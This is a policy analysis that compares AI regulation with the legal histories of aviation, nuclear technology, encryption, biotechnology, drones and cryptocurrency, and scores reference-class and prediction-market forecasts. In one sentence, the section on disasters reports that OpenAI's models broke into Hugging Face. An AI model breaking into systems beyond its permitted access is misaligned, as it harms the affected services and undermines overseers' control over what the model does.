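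## Nuclear technology, encryption and aviation

People who think the most capable AI could cause a catastrophe usually compare it with aviation, nuclear technology or encryption rather than cars or cryptocurrency. Treated as forecasts, these comparisons point to very different laws, from pilot licences to state ownership.

### Aviation

Orville Wright made the first powered flight on 17 December 1903. On 20 May 1926, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which told the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. The British Parliament had already let the government ban flights over particular places in June 1911, and Britain introduced licences for pilots and aircraft in 1919. Connecticut also passed an aviation law in 1911, 15 years before the federal act.

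The United States passed a federal aviation law 22 years after the first flight. If ChatGPT is the equivalent of the Wrights' aeroplane, the same lag would put a federal AI law in 2045. Measured from the end of the First World War, when civil flying became a business, the lag is seven and a half years, which would put the AI law in 2030.

The aviation industry wanted the federal act. After the First World War, stunt pilots bought cheap surplus aeroplanes and often crashed them. Manufacturers and would-be airlines believed that the public would not fly until the government vouched for the aeroplanes, and in late 1925 President Coolidge's advisory board agreed. AI companies need a government certificate less, because hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots without one.

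Accidents changed aviation law more than the collapse of FTX changed crypto law. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and in August 1958 Congress created the agency that is now the FAA. By then the federal government had been regulating flight for 30 years. A disaster probably changes the law more when lawmakers have an existing system to strengthen.

### Nuclear technology

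The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs and reactors need. As Vermeer notes, the act also barred the government from exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy.

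Congress could act within a year because the government already controlled nuclear technology. The army had built the bomb in secret with federal money, no company sold nuclear products, and the government's factories needed a peacetime owner. Members of Congress argued for ten months, mostly about whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge, and hardly anyone opposed having a law.

A 1954 act let private companies build and run reactors under licence, which moved nuclear law from a state monopoly towards a regulated industry. AI began with private companies, so an equivalent of the 1946 act would have to take away rights or property they already have. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the wartime Manhattan Project to develop AI with human-level abilities. If Congress funded one, the 1946 act would become a much better precedent.

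International law took far longer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1968, almost 23 years after Hiroshima. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up. Hatz cites an argument that the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and so shared an interest in preventing other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

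No such shared interest exists yet for AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) rates the conditions for coordination on AI as worse than those for past arms control on most of eight dimensions, though these are one consultant's qualitative judgements. Governments quickly produced an AI treaty, the Council of Europe's convention of September 2024, but it concerns human rights and democracy and doesn't limit who may build which AI systems. A forecasting question about "an AI treaty" should therefore specify what the treaty must restrict.

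#### What researchers use the nuclear analogy for

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works that combined AI with nuclear terms. She kept the ones that mainly aimed to draw lessons for AI, and sorted the resulting 43 into four problem areas:

- **Early development.** These works study the years around 1945. One points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and warns AI developers not to postpone safety research in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead.
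- **International security.** Some adapt the theory of deterrence. In one proposal, rival powers would hold back from seeking dominance through AI because each could sabotage the other's projects.
- **International institutions.** Many discuss an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Most doubt that governments could simply copy it, since software is harder to inspect than uranium.
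- **Domestic safety.** These works look at how regulators oversee reactors. They are the most optimistic, and some would require developers to show that risks stay below a set limit.

Hatz values the nuclear analogy for its warnings, the wider range of policies it opens up, and concepts such as deterrence. It is much weaker as a template. She observes that early works concentrated on the 1940s, while more recent ones often look at later inspections and treaties. The choice of period matters a great deal to a forecaster, because the events of 1946 suggest a fast national monopoly and those of 1968 a slow international bargain.

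Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed several plans for international control of atomic energy, including the Baruch Plan, though such ideas would normally have seemed naive. They adopted none of these plans, so serious discussion of a radical plan for AI is weak evidence that governments will carry it out.

### Encryption from 1977 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, governments were its main users. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Their work worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones.

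In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineering society that was about to host a talk by Hellman's group, warning that publishing such work could break arms export law. Vermeer attributes the warning to the agency, but Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The talks went ahead that October. Hellman presented his students' papers for them because Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily.

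The government also used patent law. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered a Wisconsin professor, George Davida, to keep his own encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. It lifted the order within a few months, after protests.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried to get a law drafted modeled on the Atomic Energy Act. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, quotes an internal NSA history that described the bill as "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free trade from military restrictions, and the Carter administration wanted less Pentagon control over academic research. A forecaster who expected the law to treat cryptography like nuclear technology would have been wrong, though the comparison was plausible at the time. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) covered public cryptography and atomic secrets in the same report.

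Inman had to settle for voluntary review. A group that included academics and the NSA's general counsel rejected compulsory review and recommended that researchers send the agency their papers when submitting them to journals. Diffie and Landau (2002) call the NSA's attempt to get legal powers a dramatic failure. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the researchers. Wallerstein points out that cryptography was an easy case because the field had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and the agency understood the work. The NSA still feared that it might miss a "blockbuster" paper. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the arrangement lasted about a decade and broke down as uses for cryptography multiplied.

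Export law gave the government more power over products. It classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed permission to sell it abroad. They generally got permission only for weak versions, or for products that let the authorities obtain a copy of the decryption key. As banks and online shops came to depend on encryption, American companies lost sales to foreign rivals because of the controls.

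Vermeer dates the start of the decline of export controls on encryption to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), in which an expert committee concluded that the benefits of wider encryption use outweighed the drawbacks. Lawsuits also challenged the controls as limits on free speech. In January 2000 the government let companies export most consumer encryption of any strength after a single review. Weak versions made to comply with the old rules stayed in use, and security researchers were still finding vulnerabilities caused by them in 2015.

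### The NSA and AI research in December 2026

The NSA is worried about cryptography research again. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the agency called for an immediate speed-up in replacing older encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause such research and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that neither side had confirmed the request by 4 December.

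The next day, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

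*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked for a pause and that it is unclear whether every company complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs to* (Barrett, 2026) describes the agency disputing such reports on 8 December. These conflicting accounts would make it difficult to resolve a forecasting question on whether the government requested a pause, even though the events have already happened.

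As in 1980, only a few organisations do the work, the agency understands it, and the government seems to be relying on cooperation. But Hellman's group wanted to publish better ways to protect messages, and a growing industry wanted to sell them. The 2026 findings concern ways to break encryption. The companies chose to withhold them and have little commercial reason to publish an attack, so the collapse of voluntary review in the 1980s is a poor guide to how long this cooperation will last.

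The government was already building a voluntary system. In September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October he put the director of national intelligence and the head of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The intelligence director cited the accord when the companies disclosed the weaknesses.

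VandeHei goes further, reporting that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He names no models and no legal power, so his article is weak evidence. But if he is right, the United States can already block some releases in practice, and a forecaster who counts only published laws would miss this.

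### RAND's comparison

Vermeer's study for RAND compares four earlier technologies by features that might determine which form of governance suits AI. The first four rows come from his table, and the last comes from his discussion.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
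| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agreement on the danger | Yes | Few dangers foreseen | For a time | In the 1970s, less since |

Vermeer thinks a nuclear-style regime might suit dangerous, expensive AI, but he doubts that speculative risks could produce the kind of agreement that followed Hiroshima. If people could build dangerous models on ordinary computers, he thinks hardware controls might fail, and aggressive controls could repeat the encryption dispute, in which security policy harmed American business.

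Nobody has shown that these conditions predict law. With four technologies and five features, many explanations fit. Vermeer notes that the features of his nuclear scenario could also describe automated vehicles, which several American states allow on public roads without any federal approval of the driving software. AI also has features from both sides of the table, because training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which governments can track, but anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it.

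### If governments see AI as a weapon

Judging from the table, governments treat AI like the internet for now. Encryption, the best test case, suggests that they would not necessarily treat AI like nuclear technology if they came to see it as a weapon. The US government classed encryption as a weapon for decades, but Congress never gave the government a monopoly over it, and the government relaxed its export controls once enough businesses needed the product.

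AI chips are a second test. In October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT's release, the Commerce Department used existing export law to start requiring licences to sell the most advanced chips to China, citing their military uses. Hatz explains that researchers compare chips with uranium because both are physical and few companies can make the most advanced chips. But chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and nuclear technology has no equivalent of a finished AI model that thieves can copy.

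The government has had less success with rules on the models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first export controls on the most advanced AI models, covering only those that developers had not made public. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the controls.

| What the government tried to control | Legal tool | Result by December 2026 |
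|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium, from 1946 | New statute and state ownership | Companies may own them under licence |
| Encryption research, from 1977 | Secrecy orders, then voluntary review | Review lapsed after about a decade |
| Encryption products, until 2000 | Arms and export law | Government dropped most limits |
| AI chips, from October 2022 | Export law | In force, with repeated changes |
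| AI models, from January 2025 | Export law | Withdrawn before companies had to comply |
| AI research on code-breaking, 2026 | Reported request to pause | Disputed |

Controls on physical things have lasted better than those on knowledge or software, although six cases are too few to prove a rule. Chip controls have been less stable than nuclear ones. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again three months later, and in December agreed to let Nvidia sell a much more powerful one. Uranium never had a comparable commercial market creating pressure to loosen the controls.

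Seeing AI as a weapon therefore seems to make export controls, secrecy and informal pressure more likely, all of which officials can use without a new statute. It has not yet led to state ownership or a licensing law. When the Atomic Energy Act passed in 1946, nobody outside the government had a nuclear business to lose. A similar act for AI would face companies with money to fight it and a public that uses their products every day. A law limited to one dangerous ability, such as breaking encryption, would threaten far fewer companies and users, so it is more likely than a licensing law for AI in general.

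## How well the histories fit AI law

By December 2026, privacy law looked like a good guide to AI law and nuclear law a poor one, but that is easy to see in hindsight. To find out whether the older technologies work as a reference class, a forecaster has to record when the same legal events happened for each one and check how well their timelines predict one another.

### The dates side by side

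The table counts from two starting points, the technology's invention and the date when it became a business or reached the public. Invention means the date when someone got it to work in something like its modern form.

| Technology | Invention | Business or public use | First binding rule anywhere | First US state law | First dedicated federal statute | First broad EU law | First major postponement, repeal or loosening |
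|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Dec 1903 | Nov 1918 | 1911, Britain | 1911, Connecticut | May 1926 | – | – |
| Nuclear | Dec 1942 | Aug 1945 | Aug 1946, US | – | Aug 1946 | 1958, Euratom treaty | 1954, US state monopoly |
| Internet platforms | 1974 | Apr 1995 | Feb 1996, US | 1997, Nevada, on spam | Feb 1996 | 2000, on online commerce | Apr 2018, US liability shield |
| Biotechnology | 1973 | Apr 1976 | Feb 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts | Late 1970s, Maryland and New York | July 2016, on food labels | Apr 1990 | 1978, US guidelines |
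| Encryption | 1976 | 1982 | Before 1976, export law | – | None | – | Jan 2000, US export rules |
| Drones | By 1981 | Jan 2010 | 2002, Australia | 2013 | Feb 2012 | 2018 | 2020, EU start date |
| Self-driving cars | Oct 2005 | Oct 2010 | June 2011, Nevada | June 2011, Nevada | None | 2019, in a car safety law | 2025, US crash reporting |
| Cryptocurrency | Jan 2009 | July 2010 | Mar 2013, US | June 2015, New York | July 2025, on stablecoins | June 2023 | 2024, California's licensing law |
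| AI | Autumn 2012 | Nov 2022 | Mar 2022, China | 2019, Illinois, on job interviews | May 2025, on intimate images | Aug 2024 | Aug 2025, Colorado |

Several of the starting dates are a matter of choice. The nuclear history starts with the first reactor, in Chicago, and the self-driving car history starts with a desert race that driverless vehicles finished in 2005. The AI history starts in autumn 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current boom. The business dates include the opening of the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, Google's announcement that it was testing cars on public roads, and the first popular camera drone, made by the French company Parrot. Drones have no clear date of invention, but it can be no later than 1981, when the FAA issued guidelines for the radio-controlled aircraft that hobbyists were already flying.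 Electric cars are missing because companies were already selling them in the 1890s.

The entry for AI's first federal statute is also debatable, because the Take It Down Act covers real images as well as AI-made ones. In June, the law firm Steptoe's selective tracker of federal AI legislation (2026) listed the Act as the only enacted law.

### Lags and unfinished cases

The next table shows the lags between these dates, in years. The last column counts only *general* federal statutes, those that cover a technology broadly, so it includes the 1926 aviation act but not the law on food labels.

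| Technology | Invention to first dedicated federal statute | Business use to first dedicated federal statute | Business use to first general federal statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet platforms | 22 | 0.8 | More than 31 |
| Nuclear | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drones | 31 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Aviation | 22.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Cryptocurrency | 16.5 | 15.0 | More than 16 |
| Self-driving cars | More than 21 | More than 16 | More than 16 |
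| Biotechnology | 43 | 40.3 | More than 50 |
| Encryption | More than 50 | More than 44 | More than 44 |
| **Median, finished cases only** | 22.2 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| **Median, all eight** | 22 to 27 | 11.2 | More than 16 |
| AI | 12.6 | 2.5 | More than 4 |

Measuring the lag from business use instead of invention cuts the median for finished cases from 22 years to under five, but the range hardly narrows, from 3.7–43 years to 0.8–40. AI's lags also shorten when measured from a later start. The EU's AI Act came almost 12 years after AlexNet but only 20 months after ChatGPT, and China's first rules came nine and a half years after AlexNet but nine months before ChatGPT.

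The entries marked "more than" are the censored cases, and the last column shows how much shorter the lag looks without them. Only nuclear technology, drones and aviation got a general federal statute, with a median lag of 2.1 years. A forecaster who used only those three would have expected a general AI statute around the start of 2025. The other five have waited at least 16 years each. Their final lags are unknown, but all five are longer than the other three, so the median of all eight must be more than 16 years. A forecast based on that median puts the AI statute in 2039 or later.

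The same column gives a rough estimate for AI from today. AI has been in business use for four years and has no general federal statute. Six of the eight technologies were in the same position after four years, and only one of them, aviation, has got such a statute since.

### Predicting each technology from the others

If the eight technologies formed a class, a forecaster should be able to predict any one's lag fairly accurately from the other seven. The table shows the results of this test for the lag from business use to the first dedicated federal statute. Each prediction is the median lag of the other seven, counting technologies that still have no such statute.

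| Technology hidden | Predicted lag (years) | Actual lag | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet platforms | 15.0 | 0.8 | 14.2 too long |
| Nuclear | 15.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 too long |
| Drones | 15.0 | 2.1 | 12.9 too long |
| Aviation | 15.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 too long |
| Cryptocurrency | 7.5 | 15.0 | 7.5 too short |
| Self-driving cars | 7.5 | More than 16 | More than 8 too short |
| Biotechnology | 7.5 | 40.3 | 32.8 too short |
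| Encryption | 7.5 | More than 44 | More than 36 too short |

The prediction is typically off by 13 or 14 years, which in half the cases is more than the lag itself. It is too long for every fast technology and too short for every slow one because there is no typical lag. Congress acted within about two years on three technologies and took at least 15 on four, with only aviation in between. Counting from invention reduces the typical error to about seven and a half years, if the unfinished lags are treated as ending today, but that is still too large to be useful.

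Together, the eight histories put the first dedicated federal AI statute in early 2034 if the count starts with ChatGPT, and at the end of 2034 if it starts with AlexNet. The two dates are close only by coincidence. If the Take It Down Act counts as such a statute, both forecasts are about nine years too late. They also rely on events after November 2022, such as the 2025 stablecoin law. Based only on what was known then, the median lag was at least 9.8 years, which gives autumn 2032 at the earliest.

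The time EU regulations take to go from proposal to entry into force is a much better guide. This report has so far given both dates for five of them: the GDPR (52 months), the DSA (23), MiCA (33), the gene-editing regulation (36) and the AI Act (39). Predicting each from the average of the other four gives errors of 19, 17, 4.5, 1 and 3 months. For the AI Act the prediction is 36 months, or late April 2024, and the Act entered into force that August. The comparison works because the same institution does the same job each time, and because the starting point is a public document, not an invention whose date is disputed.

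The 36-month figure also has a censoring problem, because it comes from five proposals that all became law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a 2017 proposal on privacy in electronic communications and a 2022 proposal on liability for AI. The figure therefore estimates how long a proposal takes to become law if it passes, and can't be used to estimate how likely it is to pass.

### The shape of the law

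The next table scores the histories on what the laws looked like rather than when they arrived. It answers six questions about each history as it stood at the end of 2022. A dash means there was no clear answer by then. The last column counts how many of the clear answers match AI's record to December 2026.

| History | States acted before Congress | Broad EU law before a general act of Congress | Narrow federal law came first | Deadlines slipped | Regulators or courts used old law first | Disaster led to an act of Congress within three years | Matches with AI |
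|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | 5 of 5 |
| Self-driving cars | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | No | 4 of 4 |
| General online privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – | No | 4 of 5 |
| Cryptocurrency | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | 3 of 3 |
| Online liability | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | – | 3 of 5 |
| Drones | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | – | 2 of 5 |
| Aviation | Yes | – | No | – | – | Yes | 1 of 3 |
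| Encryption | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | 1 of 1 |
| Nuclear | No | No | No | – | No | – | 0 of 4 |
| **AI** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not so far | |

The scores overstate how well the histories at the top of the table fit AI law. The answer for AI is "yes" on five of the six questions, so a forecaster who knew no history could have got five right by always answering "yes". The questions were also written by people who already knew what had happened with AI. The low scores are better evidence. Aviation, nuclear technology and drones all got a general federal statute, and forecasters who relied on them would have expected Congress to act early and broadly on AI.

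**States before Congress.** The forecast that states would act before Congress is the clearest success. Five histories supported it, and several states have put duties on AI companies while Congress has passed no general AI law.

The EU passed a broad AI law before Congress, as these histories suggested it would. But a forecaster would not have learned from any of them that China would write binding rules before either, because people who use these histories mostly compare America with Europe.

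Congress has written a dedicated statute for six of the eight older technologies, though for three of the six it wrote only narrow ones. That record is less bleak than Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2025 statement, quoted by the Cato Institute, that members of Congress had proved "they cannot legislate on emerging technology". AI also has only a narrow statute, if the law on intimate images counts.

**Slipping deadlines.** The histories of electric cars and drones suggested that AI law's deadlines would slip, while those of the GDPR and the DSA suggested they would hold. So far the results are mixed. The EU and Colorado postponed duties, but California's frontier law and the EU's duties for general-purpose models started on time. The general-purpose duties complicate the usual explanation, that deadlines slip when technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament, the Commission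 had not requested standards for these models by October 2026. It pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. Whether a deadline holds seems to depend on whether companies have a usable way to comply by then, even if it isn't an official standard.

US federal agencies also missed deadlines. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws gave several agencies until 11 March. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, found that only the Justice Department had met the deadline, by setting up its litigation task force. By late June the Commerce Department had not published its list of burdensome state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission's policy statement was more than two months late.

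Courts and agencies applied existing law to AI before Congress wrote anything new, as the histories of crypto and biotechnology suggested they would. In biotechnology, where the 1986 arrangement among agencies has lasted 40 years, this reduced the pressure for new legislation, but with AI it has not. According to Just Security, the industry first argued that existing law already covered the risks, and state legislators rejected that argument in nearly 100 measures across 38 states.

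Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that early laws about a specific technology are hard to remove, even when they are bad, because they create expectations and businesses that depend on them. They would rather let courts extend doctrines such as defamation and product defects to AI. If lawmakers do legislate, their paper, *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, recommends "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until regulators are ready to enforce it. Section 230 and the internet tax ban fit this account, as do the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which lasted a quarter of a century. The AI laws in Colorado and the EU do not fit it, since legislators changed both within about two years.

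### Do disasters cause laws?

People often say that Congress will regulate AI after something goes badly wrong. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, said in November 2026 that a crisis could build enough support to overcome President Trump's opposition, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). As a rough test of this claim against the histories, the table shows whether Congress passed a law on the problem itself within three years.

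| Event | Did Congress act on it within three years? | Who else acted |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | Yes, after 12 months | – |
| Airliner collision over the Grand Canyon, June 1956 | Yes, after 26 months | – |
| ChoicePoint data theft, February 2005 | No | About twenty states, that year |
| Death of Elaine Herzberg, March 2018 | No, and a pending bill died | Car safety regulator, after 39 months |
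| Collapse of TerraUSD, May 2022 | No, but a reserve rule after 38 months | – |
| Collapse of FTX, November 2022 | No | Prosecutors, within months |

Congress acted in time in two of the six cases, and in both the federal government already owned or regulated the technology. In the other four, the federal government had done neither, and states, prosecutors or agencies moved first. Congress can also act without a disaster, since no single accident preceded Section 230, the spam law, the 2012 drone deadlines or the food-labelling law.

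AI had its own test in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" afterwards, above all among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By the autumn the administration had a task force and a voluntary accord with six companies, and the European Commission had sent its formal questions. Congress had passed nothing. In late September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that the only legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak measure on electricity bills. Eight months is too short to judge against a three-year window, but events so far have followed the order that FTX and ChoicePoint would have suggested.

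A disaster may also produce a law that doesn't work. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* is a 2026 law review note on what industrial history can teach people who regulate AI. It counts the American steamboat acts of 1838, 1852 and 1871 among laws that failed to prevent the harm they were meant to stop, and argues that early rules for new technologies tend to lack technical expertise and central oversight. A forecaster who correctly predicts the date of a first statute may therefore still be wrong about when the problem will be under control.

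### When Congress overrides the states

Supporters of preemption can list many precedents. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* cites federal laws on aviation, copyright (1976), telecommunications (1996) and internet taxes (1998). Congress passed all of these laws, so the list can't show how often such attempts succeed. The next table includes the failures.

| Attempt to override state or local law | Result | Did it offer a federal rule instead? | Was the subject one narrow business practice? |
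|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for users' posts, 1996 | Passed | Yes | Yes |
| Internet taxes, 1998 | Passed | No | Yes |
| Spam, 2003 | Passed | Yes, a weaker one | Yes |
| Food labels, 2016 | Passed | Yes, a weaker one | Yes |
| Genetic research, 1977–78 | Failed | Yes | No |
| Data breach notices, from 2005 | Failed | Yes | Yes |
| Drones, 2016 | Failed | Partly | No |
| Self-driving cars, 2017–18 | Failed | Partly | No |
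| General privacy, 2022 and 2024 | Failed | Yes | No |
| Ten-year pause on AI laws, 2025 | Failed | No | No |

The condition people mention most often for overriding state law is a federal replacement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concludes from the history of emerging technologies that Congress does not usually override state law without one. The successful bills generally fit this pattern, but most of the failed ones offered a replacement too, so offering one is weak evidence that a bill will pass.

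Narrowness distinguishes the successes from the failures better. All four successes dealt with a single commercial practice, but only one of the six failures did. Narrow bills avoid the arguments about safety and rights that stopped the self-driving and privacy bills.

Data breach notices are the exception, and they suggest a second condition, that one state's ruling or law threatens to change what companies offer across the whole country. This happened in 1996, 2003 and 2016. Vermont's label would have gone on national packaging, and California's spam law would have applied to anyone emailing Californians. This fits one aim the Carnegie Endowment finds behind federal preemption, which is to stop an outlier state from imposing its preferences on everyone else. State breach laws, by contrast, were much alike, and a company could comply with all of them by sending more letters. The federal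 spam law had the further advantage that many states had already adopted its main provisions (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), so Congress was partly copying the laws it replaced.

In 2025 Congress cancelled California's car rule by simple majority, which it could do only because the rule depended on federal permission. Lawsuits can also stop a state law without any act of Congress. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The state's attorney general agreed the same day not to enforce the law temporarily, and the court blocked the law three days later, according to Jung. Because Colorado did not fight the suit, the case is weak evidence of how a contested one would end. Jung adds that lawsuits deal with one law at a time.

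A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI goes further, arguing that the United States has always divided authority over important new technologies by trial and error, with Congress overriding narrow categories of state law after the states have acted. The four successes fit that description, but the aviation and nuclear acts fit it less well because Congress wrote broad laws when there was little or no state law to react to.

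By these conditions, the June 2026 House draft had a poor chance. It did offer a federal rule, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes its override of state law as narrower than the rejected pause. But it dealt with catastrophic risk, about which people disagree, and the state laws it would have suspended cost developers little. The industry was also divided. Jung reports that Anthropic wanted any override read narrowly, in favour of the states. A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve even as a basis for discussion.

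The elections have since changed who would have to agree to an override of state AI laws. Democrats won at least 55 Senate seats and 256 in the House, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) concludes that the result upended Republican plans for an override. One would now have to pass a Democratic Congress, with at least five Republican votes in the Senate if all 55 Democrats support it, and would probably need President Trump's signature. Lori Trahan, who released the June draft with a Republican, now plans a bill that would have independent experts test leading models, according to Claims Journal. If such a bill included an override, it would be more like the failed privacy bills than the spam law, because it would set a strong federal rule on a broad subject.

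### Eight cases that someone chose

All of these results depend on a few technologies that happen to interest writers on AI, and adding one more can change them considerably. Steamboats, for example, are no worse a comparison than aeroplanes. Robert Fulton began a commercial service in 1807, and the first steamboat act came in 1838, almost 31 years later. Adding steamboats to the other eight cases raises the median lag between business use and a first federal statute from 11.2 years to 15, and moves the forecast for AI from early 2034 to late 2037.

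The evidence for the preemption conditions is weaker still. With ten attempts and any number of features to choose from, someone looking back can always find a feature that separates the successes from the failures. The two conditions offered here came from looking at the results, so they deserve some trust only if they also predict the outcomes of the next attempts.

The cases also influence one another. The FAA's powers over drones come from the aviation statutes, and some legislators wrote both privacy laws and AI laws. The eight cases therefore provide less information than eight independent ones would.

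### Which reference classes held up

Reference classes worked best when they covered institutions doing familiar work. A forecast based on earlier EU regulations was within a few months of the AI Act's actual entry into force. The histories of privacy, biotechnology and self-driving cars were a good guide to what happened in the US, where Congress argued for years while states legislated. Past schedules that depended on something unfinished, such as California's 1990 quotas, were a good guide to the problems with the EU's schedule for high-risk duties.

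Forecasts based on a technology's age failed. Changing the starting date shifted them by years, and one technology's timeline did not predict another's. Comparisons with licensed technologies also did badly for general AI models. The histories of drones, aviation and nuclear technology all suggested that companies would need permission to operate, but no government has required it apart from China's checks on public chatbots. Platform liability, the most famous internet precedent, wrongly suggested an early federal shield from lawsuits.

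Some of these comparisons cannot be tested yet. Going by the internet tax ban, a temporary override would become permanent, but Congress has not passed one. An agency told to write AI rules would be late, judging from drones and food labels, but Congress has not yet given any agency that job. Colorado's replacement law will be another test. The state proposed rules to implement it in August 2026, according to Proskauer, and the law is due to take effect in January. Nuclear technology scored worst, but supporters of that comparison always meant it as a guide to what governments would do once they agreed that AI was extremely dangerous. Governments do not agree on that yet, so the low score shows only that nuclear technology was the wrong class for 2022 to 2026.

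## Published forecasts of AI law and their results

Forecasts published in advance avoid the hindsight that affected the earlier tests, and several websites collect them. On Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and a site run by RAND, users state probabilities, which each site combines into one crowd forecast. On the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 26 cents implies a probability of about 26%.

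### A federal law before 2026

The most carefully worded question was the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates...*, which covered laws enacted before 1 January 2026 that explicitly mentioned AI, imposed binding requirements and targeted AI rather than technology in general. Executive orders, research funding and study committees did not count. The crowd put the chance at 4% on 1 May 2025, judging from the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, and at 1% by the close. No such law passed, so the May forecast has a Brier score of 0.0016 and the final one 0.0001.

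Those excellent scores depend on how one law is classified. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed that May, arguably met the criteria because it mentions AI, bans publishing certain AI-made images and gives a federal agency power to enforce its rules on platforms. RAND had excluded it in advance in its background text, reasoning that the act deals with publishing content and does not directly regulate AI systems. If the act had counted, the 1% forecast would have scored 0.98, almost the worst possible.

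In January 2025, 25 Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 65% in *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, which had the same deadline. Part of the gap between this forecast and RAND's final 1% comes from timing, since the 65% came almost a year earlier. By September the Metaculus forecast had fallen to 5%, according to a list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI...* (2025). It reached 1% in October.

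The definition of "AI regulation" could explain some of the rest. At the rough rates estimated earlier from the history of internet law, the chance of a general technology statute in any one year is about 3%, and the chance of a narrow one is about 20%. Counting narrow laws could therefore justify a forecast about 17 points higher, but the gap in early 2025 was about 60 points. Forecasters who thought the Take It Down Act would count had a better reason for a high forecast, because the Senate had already passed it in December 2024. But the crowd forecast was 5% four months after Trump signed the act, so by then few forecasters can have thought it counted. If it did not count, the January forecast scores 0.42, which is worse than a flat 50% would have scored.

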